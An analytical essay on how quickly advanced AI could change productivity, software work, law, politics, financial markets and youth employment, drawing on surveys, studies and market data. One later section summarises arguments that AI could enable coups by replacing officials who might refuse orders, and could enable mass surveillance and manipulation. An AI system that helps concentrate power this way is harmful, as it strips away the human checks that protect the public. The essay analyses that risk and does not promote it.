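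Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, yet 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. One reason may be that firms have adopted AI without using it much. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI at work themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. At that rate, an AI that doubled their speed while they used it would save them about 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

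The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, which can miss some benefits. If an accounting firm halves the time an audit takes but has to halve its fees to compete, its sales per employee may not change, even though its clients benefit from the lower fees.

Executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or 2.25 percent in the United States. These gains are far smaller than those in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. But executives know more about their own firms than about the future of AI, and probably few assumed that AI would soon improve itself without human help.

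### What happens when programmers write more code

Software companies show more clearly where gains disappear, because their systems record each step of the work. Programmers took up AI early. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check. The company did not limit how much AI its staff could use, so the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than an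 average.

Monthly pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 to 44.3, and changed little when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with experience. He and colleagues' main estimate, which allows for other changes at the company, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14 to 18 percent. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

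As at Anthropic, the extra code put a strain on the people who check it. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to do. The company responded mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but the code could still be hard to maintain in five years.

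AI also raised output more in newer code. The gain was 44 percent in code collections that the company had started since 2022, but only 12 percent in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Old code may limit the gains from AI much as belt-driven machinery limited the gains from electricity in factories, but it also uses older programming languages, which could explain part of the difference.

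None of this shows whether customers got more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of software production in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

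| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since AI tends to write long programs. But the gain from AI also shrinks between commits and releases, from 180 percent to 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In the simple formula for two equally weighted inputs, that elasticity means unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26) if human effort stayed the same. This limit does not apply to their own model, which has several stages and includes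 AI in more than one of them.

The number of new apps rose overall across four large marketplaces, with the sharpest increases in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been bad, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, which better programming won't increase.

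The two studies found the losses in different places. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI relieved much of the pressure on review within months, while in the app stores customers were the remaining obstacle.

### The case for much faster uptake

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that they draw their evidence from the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training before it could use a sepsis tool, but its doctors could open ChatGPT on their phones. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

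The AI Futures Project argues that the comparison with electricity fails because AI resembles a person. A lawyer who knows how to ask a paralegal for help already knows roughly how to use an AI, so fitting AI into existing work takes almost no effort. The project also rejects the idea that AI needs decades of practice for each job. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and the project sees no obvious reason why future AI should need more experience than a teenager. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and thinks AI companies could use superintelligent systems to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

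Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a bad measure of importance, which is fair, since a single answer can decide a tariff or a diagnosis. But an important use doesn't necessarily raise productivity. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with an AI may make fewer mistakes, which is valuable, while the hospital treats the same number of patients in the same number of beds. The hospital has added a new tool without reorganizing its work, as factories did when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors.

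The point about learning from less experience is stronger. It weakens the argument that decades of trial and error are needed, but not the need to prove to others that the technology is safe. Teenagers can drive after a few months partly because society accepts the risk they pose, but it has not yet accepted the same risk from a machine that will drive a million cars and repeat one mistake in all of them.

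The AI Futures Project concedes that industry will have more barriers, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories.

### Which delays AI could end

Much of the work of reorganising a firm is skilled office work, such as connecting new software to an old billing system, cleaning up customer records, rewriting procedures and teaching staff to follow them. Firms wait for this work because people who can do it are scarce and expensive. An AI that could replace AI researchers might well be able to do it too, if its skills carried over. It could interview every employee in a week to learn the firm's unwritten rules, which no consultant has time to do. Some employees may be reluctant to explain their jobs to an AI that could replace them.

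In an invented example, an insurer needs 24 months to reorganise its claims department: 15 for design, programming and data, three for approvals, and six to run the old and new systems side by side. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole project takes 10.5 months. But cautious insurers may wait to see how the first one does before they start, and two years leave time for only two such projects in a row. By then the leaders and their quickest imitators would have reorganised, and the rest of the industry would be starting.

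| Reason for delay | Could much better AI remove it within two years? |
|---|---|
| Too few people to adapt software and procedures | Mostly |
| Too few people to check AI's work | Mostly, where mistakes are cheap or easy to reverse |
| Knowledge that employees haven't written down | Partly |
| Managers who fear for their departments | Only if competition forces them |
| Liability for serious mistakes | Little, without a record of safe use |
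| Customers who won't switch or don't want more | Little |

A new firm with no old procedures could avoid several of these delays. In principle, AI agents could found a company, write its software, advertise it and answer its customers within days. The economy could then change without old firms reorganising, because they would lose their customers to firms that AI had run from the start. The higher gains in newer code at He and colleagues' company fit this idea.

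New competitors transformed American retail in the 1990s, when nearly all of the growth in output per worker came from new shops replacing less productive ones. But this took about a decade, and many of the new shops belonged to large chains that already had money, suppliers and a familiar name.

AI-run firms could grow faster than shops, but they would start very small. Clark forecasts autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue by November 2027. If such companies together had $50 million in revenue, they would have to grow 6,000-fold to reach $300 billion, about 1 percent of American GDP. That is between 12 and 13 doublings, which would take just over two years even if their revenue doubled every two months.

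AI-run firms would grow fastest where customers buy one job at a time and can easily judge the result, as with translation, simple software or advertising images. Even there, supply could outrun demand, as in the app stores, where developers can multiply the number of products much faster than people start using them. But an AI-run firm doesn't have to win most of a market to change it. An old firm that lost a tenth of its clients to a rival charging a tenth of the price might reorganise in months, after years of putting it off.

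AI-run firms would probably find it harder to win customers who can't judge the work until much later. A company chooses an auditor or a pension manager partly on its record, and a new AI-run firm has none. It could buy an established firm for its name and clients, but it would then have to reorganise that firm. Clients also want someone to pay for serious mistakes. Professional firms usually carry insurance for this, and insurers set the price from years of past claims. An insurer could cover an AI-run auditor without such data, but it would probably charge a lot or limit the cover until it could estimate how often the audits go wrong.

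## What law, elections and personal trust do to the pace

Besides the drug, Favaro and Clark give an election and an old friendship as examples of things that more intelligence can't speed up. Both examples are true, but people set the date of the next election and could change it, while a twenty-year friendship has to take twenty years. Many delays in public life fall between the two, because people could shorten them but still need time to argue and consent. Some changes don't have to wait for law or friendship.

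### Dates and deadlines

In 2011 the British Parliament fixed the normal interval between general elections at five years. In October 2019 a bill to hold one early became law within three days, and the country voted six weeks later, more than two years ahead of schedule.

The US Constitution is harder to change, since an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states. In 1971 the states took 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18, but they took 202 years to ratify one about congressional pay. AI could have drafted either amendment in seconds, but that would not have sped up ratification.

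The wait for an election is also shorter than the example suggests. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so almost any two-year period includes a vote. Other legal waiting periods are often much shorter.

| Delay under US federal law | Usual length | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| A new regulation takes effect after publication | At least 30 days | The agency, if it shows good cause |
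| Large employers warn workers of a mass layoff | 60 days | Congress |
| Voters elect a new House | Up to 2 years | Congress and 38 states |
| Voters elect a new president | Up to 4 years | Congress and 38 states |

People had reasons for choosing these delays. The 60 days' notice, for example, gives workers time to look for another job. If AI could do their work tomorrow, the notice period would cost their employer two months of wages but would hardly slow automation.

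Courts and legislatures are usually slow because people have to consider arguments and reach a decision. A typical federal appeal takes most of a year. AI could write the briefs in minutes, and in principle it could write the judgment too, if the public accepted that.

AI might help people agree. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested an AI mediator on groups of British volunteers who disagreed about political questions. The volunteers preferred its statements of their common ground to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the volunteers had little to lose by agreeing. A better summary may not help much when agreement requires one side to give up its job or its view.

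### What governments changed within weeks in 2020

Governments can act fast when they think they have to. On 26 March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, England's health secretary signed regulations that confined most people to their homes, and they took effect the same day. An emergency procedure in a 1984 public-health act let him do this before getting Parliament's approval, and MPs didn't debate the regulations until May.

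Parliament also passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. The act postponed England's local elections by a year, so the election calendar was one of the easier things to change. The Treasury set up a furlough scheme under the same act, which paid 80 percent of the wages of people who couldn't work, up to a limit. The scheme opened for claims a month after the government announced it.

The furlough scheme was fast because employers already reported wages to the tax authority through an electronic payroll system. Many newly self-employed people got no comparable help because the government lacked the tax records it wanted to use. If AI displaced millions of workers, a government could probably start paying them within weeks too, but it would have similar trouble with anyone its records didn't cover.

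Most of these measures ended. The lockdown rules lapsed, and the furlough scheme closed in September 2021. But courts can be too late to stop an emergency measure. In July 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that the government had used the wrong emergency power for its lockdown of March 2020. By then the lockdown had been over for more than a year, though people could still get fines back.

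Other changes lasted. American officials waived limits on video appointments under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and these visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. Congress has repeatedly extended the looser rules. It was hard to take the option away once millions of patients had got used to seeing a doctor from home.

Two years is therefore plenty of time for a government to change its rules for AI, whether by waiving approvals or banning a product. Cunningham and colleagues cite the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, after an earlier hands-off approach, as a reason to take political barriers to AI more seriously. But people may not agree that rapid AI progress is an emergency as readily as they did about the pandemic in 2020, when they could see hospitals filling up.

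### Law that arrives after the technology

Ordinary law-making is much slower, as the European Union's AI Act shows. Two years after the European Commission proposed the act, the European Parliament had not agreed on its negotiating position. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models to a proposal that had barely covered them.

| Date | Step |
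|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
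| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply in areas such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to products such as medical devices and lifts |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to hiring and credit in August 2026 and to products a year later, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect about eight months after it was proposed, whereas the original act took more than three years. Even so, the law firm Garrigues notes that it came at the last minute, nine days before the old deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU only gave itself more time.

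Whether slow institutions hold AI back depends on whether people need permission before they start. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, so a slow regulator delays the medicine. But a company can generally sell hiring software until a law restricts it, so a slow legislature lets unrestricted sales continue for longer. Slowness alone is therefore poor evidence that institutions will hold AI back.

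The postponement also has a lasting effect. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities face stricter terms. A recruiter could therefore buy software in November 2027 and keep using it outside these rules. Rapid self-improvement might bring such software under the act sooner, because software that AI kept significantly redesigning would lose its exemption.

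### Residents who refuse

Developers of data centres usually need permission, and Americans have increasingly denied it. Fortune (2026) counts six cancelled projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which also includes delays, counts at least 75 projects in that quarter, worth about $130 billion. The number blocked or delayed fell to 45 in the next quarter, worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

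Estimates of the data center investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 differ by a factor of two. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts it at $64 billion, while Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts it at about $130 billion, half of its total for the first nine months. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. It also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

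These sums are large even next to the $800 billion or more that Heatmap expects the biggest technology companies to invest in AI and data centres in 2026. But comparing them directly would overstate the effect, because developers would have spent the cancelled money over several years and some will build elsewhere. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

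Texas imposed stronger restrictions. Governor Greg Abbott acted by directive, without waiting for a new law, to pause new grid connections for large users on 3 August and environmental permits on 21 September, until officials had audited the projects (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The state faced connection requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had recorded by 2025, though developers often request more than they will build.

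In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits for data centres were still going through despite the governor's order. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the environmental agency then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. Evidently, an agency can deliberately slow down a process that automation has sped up.

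Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep the projects on hold until legislators passed stricter rules. She doesn't take office until January, so the administration that had imposed the pause was still able to lift it. The agency started reviewing permits again later in November, after the grid operator finished collecting information. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, it appears to have already approved at least one, for a $24 billion SpaceX project.

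Residents can choose to oppose a data centre, but others may be able to override them. In 2025, the US Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for AI data centres, where local councils have less say. Developers can also offer residents cheaper electricity or pay for new power lines. AI could design quieter cooling systems, but people would still decide whether they want to live near a data centre. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes an August poll in which 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, compared with roughly half the year before. If full recursive self-improvement made people more afraid of AI, opposition could grow just as companies wanted to build fastest.

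### An old friend in a weekend

Friendship takes time even when everyone is willing. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, asked new students and people who had recently moved house about the people they had met. He estimated in 2018 that two people need about 50 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close ones.

People can feel close sooner than that, but trust also depends on what a friend has done. They learn whether she is loyal by seeing how she behaves when loyalty requires a sacrifice, and that may not happen for years. Greater intelligence can improve predictions of what she will do, but people still have to wait to see it, as they do with a drug's late effects.

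Few changes in industry or markets seem to depend on friendships that take years to form, though. Strangers trade every day because they can rely on contracts, courts and reviews. For example, people stay in the homes of Airbnb hosts they have never met because earlier guests left good reviews.

The time it takes to build trust matters more between rival governments. Anthropic would like the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, which would require each country to check that the others had really stopped. Favaro and Clark point out that the equipment and trust needed for earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build, and that training an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile silo. In this case, slow trust delays a slowdown or pause, and AI development continues in the meantime.

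### Changes that need no one's permission

Favaro and Clark expect bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people feel. But people can change how they live without waiting for a new law, and some already have. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 72 percent of American teenagers said they had tried AI companions, and about a third had used them for social interaction or relationships. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August, fifteen months after releasing it, some users said they had lost a friend. The company restored it for paying customers within days.

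Other data suggest a smaller change. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists found that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The survey counted teenagers who had ever tried a companion, so both results can be right. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and spent less time with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

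Far more people ask AI for advice. According to the OpenAI study, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and nearly three in ten messages asked for practical guidance. This could affect how people vote, even if election dates stay fixed. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots that argued for a candidate shifted opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten percentage points. But these voters had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a party would find it harder to get busy or hostile voters to do so.

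Officials can hand over decisions to AI just as informally. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asks AI for a second opinion. ProPublica reported the same year that the Trump administration's cost-cutting office had used an AI tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the first few pages of each contract and misread the value of some as $34 million when they were worth about $35,000. The department said its employees had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

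A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, which would give officials a better reason to stop checking its advice. A minister who always followed that advice would in effect hand the AI her power, even though she kept her title and signature and no parliament had voted for the transfer. Nobody has good data on how often officials approve recommendations without checking them, because doing so leaves much the same record as careful review.

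### When a few people get ahead

Society can change without formal reform, most seriously when a small group gains capabilities that others lack. Cunningham and colleagues worry that faster progress would turn small technical leads into large differences in power. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If capabilities, on some measure, double every year, the leader's AI is about 19 percent better (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19). If they double every month, the same lead makes it eight times as good.

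They also suggest that while laws and democratic procedures lag behind, political elites might temporarily gain extra power and use it to capture the institutions that should restrain them. Anthropic's essay warns that AI-run organisations could watch whole populations or tailor manipulation to each person. A government that did this for eighteen months before an election could make the vote much less free, even if it were held on schedule.

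At present, anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Members of parliament got into the building and voted it down within three hours. The Constitutional Court later found that they were able to do this partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The court removed Yoon in April 2025, and the constitution then required an election within 60 days, 21 months earlier than planned.

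In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a protection against coups by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Replacing soldiers would take many robots, which may not exist within two years. Replacing officials who read reports, draft orders and monitor opponents would mostly take software, so that could happen sooner.

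No government has yet replaced its officials with AI on this scale, so the argument rests on theory and on what happened when people refused. It is also unclear whether AI would help courts, journalists and opposition parties keep up, which could matter a great deal if they had access to similar models. There is better evidence that institutions can lag behind a change without preventing it. Europe's legislators were still debating the AI Act when ChatGPT spread, and the Spanish court ruled after the lockdown had ended.

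## How financial, labour and product markets would respond

Financial markets react to news much faster than legislators do. A trader who hears about a new AI model can sell shares in the firms it threatens within seconds, before those firms lose any customers. But Favaro and Clark wrote about how markets *function*, which also covers who trades, what is scarce and whether most people still live on wages. Investors can reprice every share in an afternoon without changing any of these, so fast price movements alone do not refute their claim.

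### Why share prices move first

A share's price depends on what investors expect it to earn over many years. Suppose a software firm pays $5 per share every year and investors want a return of 5 percent. If they expect the payments to last forever, the share is worth $100. If they learn that AI will put the firm out of business in ten years, the share is worth about $39. The price falls by 61 percent immediately, although the firm's sales may not change for a decade.

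Something similar happened in February 2026, days after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do legal and other office work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about 16 percent of its value in one day, and LegalZoom lost about 20 percent. Later that month, Citrini Research published an essay imagining a 2028 in which AI had wiped out most income from work. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) recounts that the stock market then fell, though it is unclear whether the essay was the cause.

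*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that announcements of new AI abilities attract attention across the market, but that price movements differ between firms, depending on which ones investors expect to profit.

Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a good model cheaply. The shares had recovered by the summer. A sudden fall in a share price shows that investors' expectations changed, but it is weak evidence about what will happen to the firm.

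### Expected growth and interest rates

Share prices are hard to use as a forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy, because they depend on which companies profit from it. Interest rates might be a better guide. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to a person whose consumption is C. The richer she is, the less she values it, and γ measures how fast its value falls. She also discounts next year at a rate ρ because she is impatient. If she lends a dollar at a real interest rate r (the rate after inflation) and her consumption grows at rate g, she gives up C^(−γ) today and gets back

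(1 + r) × (C(1 + g))^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

She is willing to lend when the two are equal, which means that 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. For small rates, this is approximately

r = ρ + γg

With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 20 percent gives a rate of 21 percent. Economists disagree about γ, but even if it were 0.5, growth of 20 percent would give a rate of 11 percent.

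In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this relationship to infer what investors believe about AI. They consider two outcomes, growth above 30 percent a year and human extinction. Fear of extinction raises interest rates too, because people who think they may die soon have less reason to save. So if investors expected either outcome soon, long-term real rates should be very high.

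Financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI soon. Halperin put the 30-year American real interest rate at 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to central banks fighting inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded in their original post that either transformative AI is decades away or markets are badly wrong about it.

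They also checked whether growth and interest rates move together. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and keeps it until it is repaid.) But those periods overlap, so the graphs have far fewer independent observations than points.

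Low rates are also weaker evidence against rapid future growth than they seem. Suppose investors are sure of 2 percent growth for ten years, but think there is some chance that growth will then jump to 20 percent for twenty years. The same formula, with γ at 1, gives these yields on a 30-year bond.

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
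| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

The yield barely rises at first because people buy the bond mainly for the case where the boom never comes and they need the money. An observer who doesn't know exactly what the yield would be without AI could easily miss that investors see a 25 percent chance of the biggest boom in history. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but investors may still consider it a real possibility.

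### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people save more when they worry about their future income. Chow and colleagues include this effect in their formula, with a term that lowers the rate as growth becomes less predictable.

The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human work. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, roughly because workers who expect to lose out want safe savings, while the gains go to people who own shares. In an earlier model (Maresca, 2025), expectations of transformative AI pushed interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Because the direction depends on the model, the level of interest rates can't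 settle the question alone.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that the value of an extra dollar depends on the kind of economic growth. An extra dollar soon matters little if growth means ten times as much of what people already have, but even rich people might save heavily to afford new goods, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years.

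### What bond prices do when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US government bond yields fell around the release of new AI models and stayed lower for about six weeks. If interest rates rise with expected growth, yields should have risen when an impressive model appeared. The July 2026 version of the study, which reports these results, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities.

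Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people predict when general AI will arrive. The predicted date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, so faster AI progress seems to go with lower interest rates.

To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For the 17 releases, falls this large would rarely occur by chance, even after allowing for the many bonds they tested (p = 0.007 for a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 0.040 for 30 days). For all 30 releases, the figures are 0.039 and 0.132, so the longer window doesn't rule out chance. A second test, which assumes less about when companies release models, gives weaker evidence. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from a few dozen dates in three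 years when many other things moved bond prices.

In a simple model, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, AI may enrich people who already save a lot, and their extra savings would push interest rates down.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth makes government debt safer. When growth slows, the government loses a lot of tax revenue but spends only about eight cents less for each dollar lost. When growth speeds up, the extra revenue mostly reduces the deficit. The post estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. The argument is plausible for modest growth, but American taxes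 fall largely on wages, so if AI replaced workers, output could rise while revenue fell. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if investors saw the debt as safer.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The difference could reflect who gets the profits. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for years. Much of the movement may therefore have little to do with expected growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve officials are also debating the question.

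Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but it is much less clear what they expect from AI. Yields could fall because people are optimistic about public finances or because they fear losing their jobs.

### Spending, revenue and Anthropic's shares

Financial markets also affect which projects get funded, so a change in expectations can alter production before AI itself does. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to The Dangerous Economist's *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* (2026). The 2027 figure would be 3.3 percent of US GDP, more than the country plans to spend on defence.

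Outside AI, the U.S. economy looks much weaker. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) takes its title from the finding of an analyst at Pantheon. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in housing, offices and factories fell while AI spending boomed. Much of the AI hardware is imported, so the boom adds less to American output than to American spending. But builders, electricians and lenders already work in a different market than they did in 2022.

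Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how much growth would justify this spending, since the firms risk bankruptcy if their profits don't keep up. In their model, a boom makes AI capital about 2.7 times as productive, and long-term growth averages roughly 7 percent a year, with a great deal of risk. The interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from low rates.

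Predicting growth from firms' spending assumes that the firms have judged future demand correctly. In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable, and several went bankrupt because customers came too late. A growth forecast based on that spending would have been badly wrong about the next few years.

On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that this is happening again. He writes that AI firms' revenue from customers "has plateaued" far below what would justify their spending, and he mentions fears of a crash. The claim of a plateau doesn't fit the figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026. Axios reported in late September that it was near $70 billion, though that figure comes from unnamed sources and may use a different definition. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's was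 more than $65 billion at the end of July. Hanson wrote in November, so revenue could have stalled in the autumn, but a couple of months would be too short to call a plateau.

His claim about the gap is better supported. Those two figures total about $135 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the technology giants plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the giants also earn money from their own AI products, and a data centre lasts for years. But if equipment lasts five years, $800 billion of it loses $160 billion in value every year, and electricity is an additional expense.

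Investors are betting that revenue will keep growing. Anthropic was already worth almost $1 trillion in June, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 15 times its annualised revenue in July. At that valuation, it would need about $50 billion in annual profit to give shareholders a 5 percent annual return from profits.

The share offering could also change how the market works, though only a little. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who pay extra for AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. Their insurance is limited partly because they can't buy shares in private AI companies. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, so it may deserve more checking than most. If Anthropic lists its shares, people who worry about their jobs can buy some of that insurance, but those with the most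 to lose often have little money to invest.

### Young workers

The American labour market as a whole looked fairly normal in May 2026. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) noted that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Even radiologists, whom people once expected AI to replace, were still gaining jobs and pay.

The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They sort occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI can do, then compare how employment changed for workers of different ages. They adjust for changes at each firm, so a company that shrank doesn't distort the result. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, employment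 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

A relative gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people are out of work. Some took other jobs, and part of the gap comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less.

AI may also be only part of the cause. Office jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and remote work spread shortly before ChatGPT came out. A new graduate is worth hiring partly because she will learn from her colleagues, which is harder when they are at home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company before and during the pandemic. While the offices were open, engineers in the same building as their whole team received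 22 percent more feedback on their code than those with a colleague in another building. Most of that advantage disappeared once everyone worked from home. If employers noticed that juniors were learning less, they might have hired fewer of them even without AI.

The Stanford researchers tested the remote-work explanation in the first version of their paper by leaving out occupations that people can do from home, and the pattern remained. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the test excluded the jobs people worry about most, such as programming. A better test would compare young programmers at firms that went back to the office with those at firms that didn't.

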